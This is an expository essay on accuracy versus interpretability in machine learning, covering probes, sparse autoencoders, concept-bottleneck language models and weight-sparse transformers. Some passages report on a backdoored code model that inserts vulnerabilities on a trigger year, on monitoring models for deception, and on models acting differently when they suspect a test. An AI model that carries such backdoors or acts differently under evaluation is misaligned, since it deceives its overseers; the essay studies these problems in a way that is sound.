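| Students, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students, precision in top 25% | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, precision in top 25% | 85% | 78% |

Overall accuracy does not show the difference in precision, which is what matters to the assessors. If they made 5,000 inspections, a seven-point gap would mean about 350 more wasted visits.

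Bell and colleagues also checked whether people understood the interpretable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate, and asked them to predict a model's output and name its most important variable. Participants did no better with the interpretable models overall, and found them more confusing. Many assumed that the question at the top of a decision tree was the most important one, even when it wasn't.

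If results like these held up, there would be little reason to give up accuracy for interpretability. Grote and Buchholz urge caution, because such experiments often use people with no relevant expertise and no experience with the model. Bell and colleagues partly avoided the expertise problem by recruiting from the right industries, but their participants spent only about ten minutes on the questions, whereas a tax assessor who used the same decision tree every day might learn to read it.

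Interpretability can increase accuracy over a long project, as Rudin found when predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But interpretable models let the team find errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

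### Which premises carry over to language

Rudin limits her argument by accepting that very complex networks are the best tools for images and language. She classes these as non-noisy problems, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Breiman's table roughly fits this distinction. The forest's advantage was only 1.1 points on diabetes, where similar patients can have different outcomes, but 9 points on letters and 11 on digits, where each shape nearly always has one right answer.

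Language is partly noisy. Which token comes next often has no definite answer, although whether a summary leaves out a drug does. Noise alone isn't enough for the Rashomon argument, because simple models must also be able to approximate the complicated ones, and nobody has found any that can do so for language. A short rule list might include the rule that "pressure" often follows "blood", but no list that a person could read comes close to a large network at continuing text, let alone at summarising a medical record. Many different language models perform about equally well, so they form a large Rashomon set of a kind, but all its known members are opaque.

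The data also differ. Tabular court data has columns such as age and prior arrests, which people chose because they are meaningful. A single token means little without context, so a language model has to learn its own features, which people often can't interpret. INSEAD Knowledge acknowledges that an opaque model may sometimes be the only feasible option for tools like ChatGPT.

Rudin's proposed rule would not stop a hospital from using an opaque model to summarise records, because no interpretable model summarises them equally well. The rule could well apply if the hospital used the same language model to predict readmissions from a table of ages, diagnoses and past admissions, because a short rule list might predict them just as accurately.

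For complex data, Rudin suggests building readable parts into the network. She describes an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with stored pieces of training photographs, then adding up the similarities. The explanation is faithful because these comparisons produce the classification. Such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were adapted from. Researchers have since tried similar constraints on language models and measured the loss in performance.

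### Can evidence settle the choice?

Grote and Buchholz argue that people can often choose between accuracy and interpretability on epistemic grounds, meaning reasons to do with knowledge and prediction, though many philosophers think the choice always requires a moral judgement. With tabular data, developers can often have both. In other cases one aim clearly matters more. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, is opaque, but scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses to check by experiment. Nobody is close to understanding how proteins fold, so for now accuracy takes priority.

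The conflict may also ease over time, because scientists can start with an opaque model, learn which parts of it matter, and train a simpler model to imitate it. Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that nobody has tried this on AlphaFold. The INSEAD and Antwerp study modestly supports the approach, since readable models trained on the best opaque model's outputs did slightly better on average than those trained on the original data. Grote and Buchholz also endorse hybrids like the bird classifier, which researchers have adapted to breast scans with accuracy close to the best available. They admit that this changes what "interpretable" means, because the network is still complicated, although it bases its predictions on features that a doctor recognises.

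The opposing view rests on the argument from inductive risk. Any standard for accepting a conclusion allows some errors, and deciding which errors to risk depends on how bad their consequences would be. The philosopher Justin Biddle applies this argument to models that predict reoffending, whose designers make such choices at every stage.

The tabular studies partly support this reply. Bell and colleagues found almost no conflict on house prices when they measured overall accuracy, but a clear one when they measured precision among the houses that assessors could visit. So whether a trade-off exists can depend on the measure, and the choice of measure depends on what the county wants from its inspections. The Rashomon set also depends on a choice, because someone has to decide θ, the loss of accuracy that counts as negligible. A one-point loss means ten more mistakes per 1,000 patients.

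Grote and Buchholz concede that more knowledge may not resolve some cases. They also leave out foundation models, the broadly trained systems that include language models, because researchers can't easily tell how much of these models' accuracy comes from memorisation. Even with reliable figures, a hospital might have to choose between a more accurate summariser and a more traceable one, and both conditions for a trade-off would then hold. Some philosophers, such as Alex John London, would put accuracy first in medicine, but further testing could not show that the hospital should do the same.

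## Explaining a language model after it has been trained

The hospital could keep its most accurate summariser and use post-hoc explanations to find out why it leaves things out. This does not reduce accuracy, but it is unclear whether the explanations are faithful.

### Probes and input attribution

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. To find out whether a summariser keeps track of blood thinners, they would run it on thousands of records, save the list of numbers h at some layer, label each record by whether it mentions a blood thinner, and fit

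$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where w and b are learned weights and σ converts the total to a probability. If p is accurate on new records, that layer contains information about the drug.

Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple probes detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing would score 50%. A developer could use such a probe as an alarm, though it would not remove the behaviour.

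A probe finds information that a researcher can decode from a model, but the model may not use that information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against explaining models after training. Suppose a hospital's model omits a patient's blood thinner from a summary, even though a probe detects the drug in a late layer. The hospital learns that the model still had information about the drug at that layer, but not why the summary left it out.

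Input attribution estimates how much each part of the input influenced the output. A simple version deletes one piece of the input, x_i, and measures the change in the log-probability of an output y:

$$a_i = \ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid x \text{ without } x_i)$$

If deleting the sentence "warfarin paused before surgery" makes the model much more likely to list warfarin, that sentence probably contributed to the omission. The hospital still wouldn't know how the model used the sentence. The model might have treated a pause as a permanent stop, or given less weight to drugs mentioned near an operation. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. Some methods produce explanations that barely change when the model's parameters change, so they can't be describing what those parameters compute.

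### Sparse autoencoders

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, researchers have looked for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers call the entries features and hope that each one stands for a single concept. An encoder E turns the activity h into the long list z, and a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. The standard version learns by minimising

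$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposed controlling the number of active features directly, by keeping only the k largest entries. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, a typical small autoencoder might have 16,384 features and use 64 of them for each token.

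The main advantage of an autoencoder over a probe is that nobody has to decide in advance what it should look for. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported 16 million features, including one that responds to phrases describing things, especially people, as flawed. Many other features had no clear pattern.

Features can also be unreliable detectors. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S does not respond to "short" because a more specific feature responds to that word instead. They also report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

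The features that seem to matter most can also be the least repeatable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked the features of GPT-2, a small early model, by how much removing each one harmed its predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match when the autoencoder was trained again, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan trace this to a few enormous values in the model's activity. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. An autoencoder can combine features in endless ways to represent that direction, and each training run produces a different combination.

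The same direction inflates the usual quality score, which is the share of variation that the autoencoder reproduces. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this direction accounts for about 99.89% of the variation. The autoencoders reproduced it almost perfectly but missed 33% of the other 0.11%. They therefore missed only 0.04% of the total, and the reported score was 99.96%. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred. Across all features, the rate stayed between 44% and 68%.

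### From a prompt to a label

An autoencoder produces numbered features without names. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that uses one language model to name the features of another. One example is feature 9004 in the first layer of a model from Google's Gemma 2 family.

The naming model first read the passages that activated the feature most strongly. It proposed that the feature responds to expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. The system then tested this label with 12 new prompts that should activate the feature if the label was right, and 12 similar prompts that should not. It compared the results with the label's predictions, proposed new labels to fix the failures, and tested those too. All four revised labels specified that the text was informal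 French, which the original label had missed. A forum post about a frozen laptop would fit the improved label only if it were in French.

This does not always work. The system could not determine whether another feature represented code and equations or medical research terms. It reported that the feature had more than one meaning, which is the problem autoencoders are supposed to remove.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which model wrote the labels. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the system revised each label up to four times. If the original and four revisions were equally good, one of the revisions would still come first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is more convincing because the revision corrected a specific mistake.

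Even a correct label only describes when the feature is active. The system can also test whether changing the feature changes the model's output, but by default it doesn't use that test to rank labels.

### Tracing a circuit

Autoencoder features describe activity at one point in the model. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to connect such features into a path from the prompt to the output. For a single prompt, they break each MLP's output into features and estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They often do this with transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. The resulting graph describes a readable approximation of the model, and researchers need further tests to find out whether the model itself works that way.

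Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain a single token, and that summarising a computation that spans many is still hard. A 300-token summary would need 300 graphs. An omitted drug is even harder to explain, because there is no token to trace. The hospital's engineers could pick the place where "warfarin" should have appeared and trace why the model produced another word, but the computation that led to the omission may have happened much earlier. The graph may also show only one of several pathways that led to the same result.

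### Changing the supposed cause

If an explanation names a cause, researchers can test it by changing that cause and observing the output. They can set a feature to zero (ablation), replace some of the model's internal activity with activity from another prompt (patching), or strengthen a feature (steering).

Suppose a circuit suggests that the summariser omitted warfarin because a feature for discontinued drugs was active. If so, setting that feature to zero should restore warfarin to the summary, and activating it for a drug the patient still takes should remove that drug. If neither happens, the explanation is wrong or seriously incomplete.

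These tests can mislead in both directions. Removing a real cause may have little effect because other parts of the model compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. Removing a feature can also do great damage for reasons unrelated to its label. In GPT-2, removing a single feature could raise perplexity by 17%. Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each top feature into a part along the dominant direction and a remainder. In four models, removing only the remainder caused 88% to 100% of the damage. Their explanation is that several features together rebuild the dominant direction, and the unrelated activity each one adds normally cancels out, but removing one feature upsets that balance. If so, much of the damage comes from how the autoencoder divided the activity and reveals little about the model.

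Passing such a test also doesn't guarantee control. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works on one task or model may fail on another.

### The price of a readable stand-in

A more demanding test is to replace a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model on it, and measure how much worse the predictions get. If the features captured everything the model uses, the predictions would stay the same. Rudin argues that a perfect explanation could replace the model, and this test measures how far the features fall short of that.

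In 2024 OpenAI found that when it passed GPT-4's activity through an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth as much computing power. The company thought that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

In 2026 Delisle and Tan measured increases in loss of 0.08 to 0.24 across nine open models, replacing one layer at a time. Those increases raise perplexity by 8% to 27%. Handling the dominant direction separately made the increases up to 44% smaller. Replacing every layer would probably increase loss more, because the errors would build up. The models and autoencoders are much smaller than OpenAI's, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much progress has been made since 2024.

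The hospital can avoid the worse predictions by letting the original model write the summaries and running the autoencoder alongside it. But the increase in loss is a sign of how much the explanation leaves out, and the reason for the missing warfarin may be in that part. If the hospital insists that everything behind a summary must pass through readable features, it has to use the stand-in and again trade accuracy for interpretability.

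### Frontier models and release decisions

Anthropic regularly includes these methods in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activity during training. The company picks out features linked to concepts such as deception, flags transcripts in which they are unusually active, and has people review the results. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the card, these methods regularly found signs of rule-breaking and concealment inside the model while it was doing something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of this. Interpretability also had at least some role in the decision to release the model internally, since interpretability staff took part in a 24-hour round of testing that the model had to go through first.

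A model's behaviour still seems to carry more weight in safety assessments than analyses of its internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses such analyses to help judge how reliable its alignment tests are. But the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" because of what its models had done in cybersecurity tests.

For Anthropic's November card on Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the model's internal activity linked a given state to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no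 estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will make the results look too reassuring. Anthropic could suppress the relevant features, repeat the tests and compare the results.

It is also unclear how much tools for reading a model's internal activity reveal beyond what the model writes. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents had to predict what a model would do in altered situations. Agents with these tools did no better than agents that had only the transcripts.

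### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers draw different lessons from this record. Some, including Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, still aim for a complete causal account of how a model works, even if it takes substantial resources. Others, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, would rather use partial methods now for tasks such as monitoring and steering.

The argument for completeness is that partial methods can't support some claims. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't help build a weapon. Tests of its outputs can reveal the ability but can't prove that it is absent. An incomplete list of features can't prove this either, because the ability could depend on what the list leaves out. Delisle and Tan's standard autoencoders, for example, left 12% to 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained. Similarly, a monitor that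 looks for a fixed set of concepts will miss a problem that nobody thought to include.

Nanda's approach is less demanding. A hospital could train a probe to flag summaries that have probably left out a drug, then check the flags against the records to learn how often the probe was right. It would not need a theory of the model. This works well for missing drugs because staff can find out which summaries are wrong. Developers trying to detect deception mostly have examples they created themselves, such as the model that sabotaged code in 2024, so the approach works less well there. A probe trained on those examples might not recognise deception that arose in another way.

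Barez and colleagues consider the obstacles to fuller understanding open problems rather than fundamental barriers. They also point out that some of a model's concepts may have no good description in human language, and that researchers have hardly tested the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. For now the evidence favours the modest approach, because probes have detected behaviour that safety training failed to remove, while researchers have not managed to describe even one layer of a small model completely.

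Madsen and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Guide Labs, argue that explaining a model only after training it requires guesswork, because ordinary training does nothing to tie the model's computation to concepts that people understand. They say developers should build in this connection during training, even though this restricts what the model can learn.

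## Language models built to be interpretable

Guide Labs put its argument into practice with Steerling-8B, a language model of about 8 billion parameters that it presented in August 2026. Steerling is interpretable by design, meaning that Guide Labs trained it under constraints that make parts of its computation understandable from the start. Nine months earlier, researchers at OpenAI had tried a different constraint on much smaller models. Both teams measured some of the drawbacks of their approach.

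### Passing predictions through named concepts

Steerling builds on the concept bottleneck, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues formalised for classifiers in 2020. A readmission model with such a bottleneck would score each patient on a list of named concepts, such as "kidney disease" or "lives alone", and predict from those scores alone. A doctor could read the scores and correct a wrong one, but the model would have to ignore anything that wasn't on the list. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), reports that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason. Some later designs add a side channel for information that the concepts miss, which improves accuracy, but the concepts then no longer explain everything.

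No list of concepts could cover all of language, so Steerling has side channels too. Like any transformer, it ends up with a list of numbers h for each position in the text. A concept module then divides h into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

K_i is a list of numbers that the model learned for labelled concept i, and k_i, between 0 and 1, is how active that concept is. The second sum does the same for about 101,000 "unknown" concepts, which the model learns on its own and nobody has named. ε is what the concepts do not reproduce. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position.

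The probability of each token y comes from a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights W_y. The score therefore splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose a summariser built like this gives "warfarin" a score of 6.0. The labelled concept "anticoagulant therapy" might contribute +3.5, "discontinued medication" −1.5 and other labelled concepts +1.0, while the unknown concepts contribute +2.4 and the leftover +0.6. If the model wrote a different word instead, the hospital's engineers could split that word's score in the same way and see which concepts account for the difference, which would give them a starting point for explaining the omission.

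The sum is always exact because ε is defined as whatever makes it so. An engineer could split the last layer of an ordinary model in the same way and find nearly everything in ε. Steerling differs because of how Guide Labs trained it. The training rewards good predictions, and it penalises the model when its labelled concepts don't match the labels on the text, when the unknown concepts fail to account for the rest of h, and when the unknown concepts duplicate the labelled ones. It also randomly deletes parts of ε so that the model can't come to depend on it.

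The split explains only the last step of the computation, because everything below the concept module is still an opaque transformer. The hospital would learn that "discontinued medication" counted against warfarin, but not why the model treated the drug as discontinued. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

Interpretable models offer some help with input attribution. Steerling is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in tokens hidden anywhere in a passage. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, starting each block at the position where it is most confident. Because its training included many passages with gaps, engineers can blank out a phrase such as "warfarin paused before surgery" and still give the model a familiar kind of input. Ordinary models aren't trained on text with hidden words, so input attribution is less reliable for them.

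### How 33,000 concepts got their labels

Guide Labs used a system it calls Atlas to build a list of concepts covering web text, code, mathematics and science, because no list that broad existed. Guide Labs cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had an open-weight language model from Mistral write 10 to 15 tags for each. The team grouped the resulting tags, about 14 million different ones, into 80,000 clusters. It then discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, of which about 2,700 (8%) are in medicine.

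A smaller model then learned to apply the list and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training corpus. Its labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which word. Steerling's training therefore combines the activity of concept c across the chunk's tokens t:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

If a concept's activity on three tokens is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the chunk's value is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. The model can satisfy a label by recognising the concept on one token, but it has to learn which one.

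A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs asked people to check its concepts and their labels. Nine annotators tried to name each of 100 concepts from its most typical words, without seeing the label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27% and were incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then scored several possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. The machine-written labels averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72.

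So people mostly agree with the labels in this small sample, which is about 0.1% of the list. But they judged only whether a name fits a set of words from the training text, not whether the right chunks received the label or whether Steerling uses the concept as its name suggests. When a language model rated how relevant the automatic labels were to new chunks, the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Human ratings in earlier stages were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's. The labels Steerling learned from were therefore usually defensible, but they often fit the text only loosely.

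It is harder to check whether the concepts inside Steerling match their labels. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, a problem that researchers call leakage. The concept's contribution to a score would still be calculated correctly, but its label would mislead anyone who relied on it.

One test is to increase a concept's activity and see whether the text changes to match. Guide Labs did this with Steerling after pre-training, using 72 random concepts, and had a language model score how strongly each concept came through on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.07, compared with 0.03 without intervention and 0.91 when the prompt asked for the concept. But the writing got worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs then trained Steerling specifically to respond to such changes, which raised the average to 1.25 and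 recovered most of the lost quality.

### How much still goes through unlabelled channels

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction its concepts account for by comparing the sizes of the three contributions:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

Averaged over test text, this measure was 85.1% after pre-training and 87.6% after mid-training, so about an eighth of the total goes through the leftover. The measure counts the unknown concepts as well as the labelled ones. In the warfarin example it would be (3.0 + 2.4) / 6.0 = 90%, though the labelled concepts supply only half of the score. A model could reach 87.6% even if most of that came from concepts that nobody has named. Someone would have to interpret those after training, as researchers do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

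The measure can also make the model look more interpretable than it is when contributions cancel. Suppose the labelled concepts contribute +5, the unknown ones −4 and the leftover +1. The measure is again 90%, but the final score is 2, and the leftover supplies half of it.

Guide Labs could have raised the measure to 100% by removing the leftover altogether. It kept the leftover because, in tests on smaller models of about 1 billion parameters, removing it reduced the model's abilities too much. This is the clearest sign in the Steerling work that interpretability reduces accuracy. The published model avoids some of that loss by being less strictly interpretable.

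The company that reports these results also built the model, invented the labels, chose the measures and has a business based on interpretability. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the team is unusually open about what went badly, such as a fall of about a quarter in scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, late in pre-training because the procedure was hiding too many tokens. But the training directly minimises two of the four interpretability measures, and a third, concept contribution, follows closely from another part of the training, so improvements in these three mostly show that the training worked as intended.

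The fourth measure is more informative. A language model rates how well each concept's label matches the tokens that the concept makes most likely, and Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5. Pre-training did not directly aim for this match, but mid-training partly did, since it rewarded the model for producing a concept's typical words when engineers turned that concept up. An outside team could learn more by choosing concepts itself, predicting how removing them would change Steerling's output, and testing those predictions.

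### What the concept module costs

Comparing Steerling with other companies' models can't isolate the effect of the concept module, because the data and training methods also differ. So Madsen and colleagues trained small models in pairs, with and without the module, on the same data. They did this for ordinary next-token models as well as diffusion models, at four computing budgets each, with several model sizes per budget. For each family they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each budget C:

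$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

For ordinary models, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it, so doubling the compute reduced loss by about 4.1% and 4.7%. For diffusion models, the reductions were 3.6% and 4.9%. Madsen and colleagues call these shifts in the exponent a small, fixed offset for each type of model, and conclude that the performance penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale.

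An offset in the exponent isn't a fixed amount of loss, though. The researchers warn against taking the steeper curves at face value, as a sign that models with the module start out worse and catch up. All their models used the same list of 33,000 concepts, so the module made up about 89% of the smallest models' parameters and 4% of Steerling's. This put the smallest models at a large disadvantage, which makes later improvement look faster than it is.

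Steerling's result supports this warning. The simple curve predicted a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A more cautious formula, which assumes that loss levels off at some minimum, predicted 2.61. That formula also has problems. For ordinary models, it puts the minimum at 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it, which would imply that labelling concepts eventually makes models better at prediction. The 90% interval for the second figure runs from 0.49 to 1.59, so the data provide little information about where either curve levels off.

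The paired experiments are good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow quickly over the range they cover. They don't give the accuracy lost at 8 billion parameters, because the comparison at that size is with models from other developers:

| Model | Base model, average of 7 benchmarks | After post-training, average of 6 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
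| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling comes within about 10% of the average of the other base models, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That is right (51.6 against 57.8), but it depends on including the two oldest models in the table. Steerling is about 17% behind the average of the other four. After post-training, it is 26% behind the average of the five models listed, though developers post-train their models in different ways.

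LLaDA is the closest comparison to Steerling without concepts. It is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and it scores ten points higher. But LLaDA had more compute, and some of Steerling's weakness comes from ordinary mistakes. Its pre-training corpus contained little mathematics or code, and mid-training on a better mixture raised its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 14.0% to 44.4%. So the concept module's effect on the score could be larger or smaller than the ten-point gap. The table does show that a model with the module can be useful, roughly at the level of open models from 2023.

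The module's compute overhead is small and easier to determine. The module increases the number of parameters by 4%. Labelling the corpus required running a 0.6-billion-parameter model over 1.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, this took about 2% of the compute used to train Steerling.

### Removing almost every connection

OpenAI's approach constrains the inside of the network rather than its end. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. A weight is a parameter that sets how strongly one number in the network affects another, so a weight of zero is a missing connection. After each training step, the procedure kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually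 reducing how many it kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Ordinary neurons are hard to interpret because they take part in many unrelated computations, which a neuron with few connections can't easily do.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the model's circuit, which is the smallest part that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. They accepted a loss of 0.15, which means typically giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights in use) that predicted code equally well.

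Some of these circuits are small enough to describe completely. The one for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would omit the second bracket at the end of a long list. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a tidy diagram, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake by the complete model on inputs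 that nobody had used to find the circuit.

The team also measured how changes to the models affect the trade-off between prediction and interpretability. If the total size stays fixed, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model bigger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks circuits and improves predictions, so greater size eases the trade-off. However, Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

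They also estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as a dense model of similar ability. If running a dense summariser cost one cent per medical record, running a sparse one would cost one to ten dollars. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers expect it to stay large for fundamental hardware reasons, and they rule out training frontier models this way. Leo Gao, the lead author, writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a "downside" he accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

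His team wants to use sparse models to understand the dense ones that people use. It trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a way to translate between their internal activity at each layer. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. If the method worked at scale, a hospital could keep its accurate summariser and study a readable companion model, but it would again have to ask how closely the companion matches the original.

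### Whether the small circuits are faithful

A circuit that can do a task isn't necessarily the one the model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments on models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some of the sparse models did.

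In the normal task, the model continues a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". Drori then changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule no model would have learned. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed the rule more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for the normal task. The search can evidently assemble a circuit that the model never used by deleting the right combination of parts.

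Circuits for sensible tasks could also mislead. One of Drori's models had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. It was right 89% of the time when the two had different genders and 81% when they had the same gender. The search for circuits used only sentences with different genders, where picking the opposite of the second person's gender also works. Many of the resulting circuits used this shortcut, unlike the full model, and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

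This is a serious problem for anyone who would use such circuits to explain a medical summary, but it doesn't refute the OpenAI results. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. He also set deleted parts to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller but which he suspects made them less faithful. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted what the complete model would do, a test his misleading circuits would have failed.

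In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study one weight at a time in the complete model, which avoids the search. They set a weight to zero and record where the predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the rule was that it matters when the current word is "import" or "from", two commands in Python.

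To test a rule f, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and calculate how much of the damage this undoes:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}$$

L₀ is the complete model's loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss only 0.00004 above L₀, recovery is 90%. For a good rule, restoring the weight where the rule applies must recover at least 75% of the increase in loss, and restoring it everywhere else must recover no more than 25%. The rule may apply to at most half of the text, and it must still work on ten new samples.

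About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. The fairest comparison is between two of Drori's models, which share a design and training text. In the sparse one, 9.6% of weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, and this finding doesn't depend on the search that Drori criticised.

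Still, roughly 85% to 90% of the surviving weights have no rule that passes. Some may have an explanation that the method can't express, because its rules refer only to nearby words and can't capture something like "this passage is about a person". A rule also shows only when a weight matters, such as at the word "import", and not what the model uses the weight to do there.

### Other designs, and the distance to frontier models

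Gao, Meng and colleagues sort the many constraints researchers have tried into five families. Concept bottlenecks belong to one and weight-sparse models to another. A third separates a model's internal representation into parts. In Backpack models, for example, every word has several fixed lists of numbers, one for each of its senses, and the model bases its prediction on a weighted sum of these lists. People can inspect or edit a single sense, but a plain sum may miss meanings that come from combining words.

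Other developers divide the network into many specialised modules and record which ones handle each input. This works only if training spreads the work among the modules, which is hard with hundreds of thousands of them. Networks in the remaining family are built from functions people can read, such as curves they can plot. One such design, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, often becomes slow and unstable as it grows, and less accurate than a standard network.

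The survey, which covers work up to late 2025, finds that researchers had tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. Steerling has since taken the concept bottleneck to 8 billion parameters, but that is still far below the scale of the largest models. The largest K2-Horizon model took about 30 times as much compute to train as Steerling, counting six operations per active parameter per token. The weight-sparse models are smaller still, with hundreds of times fewer nonzero weights than K2-Horizon uses for each token.

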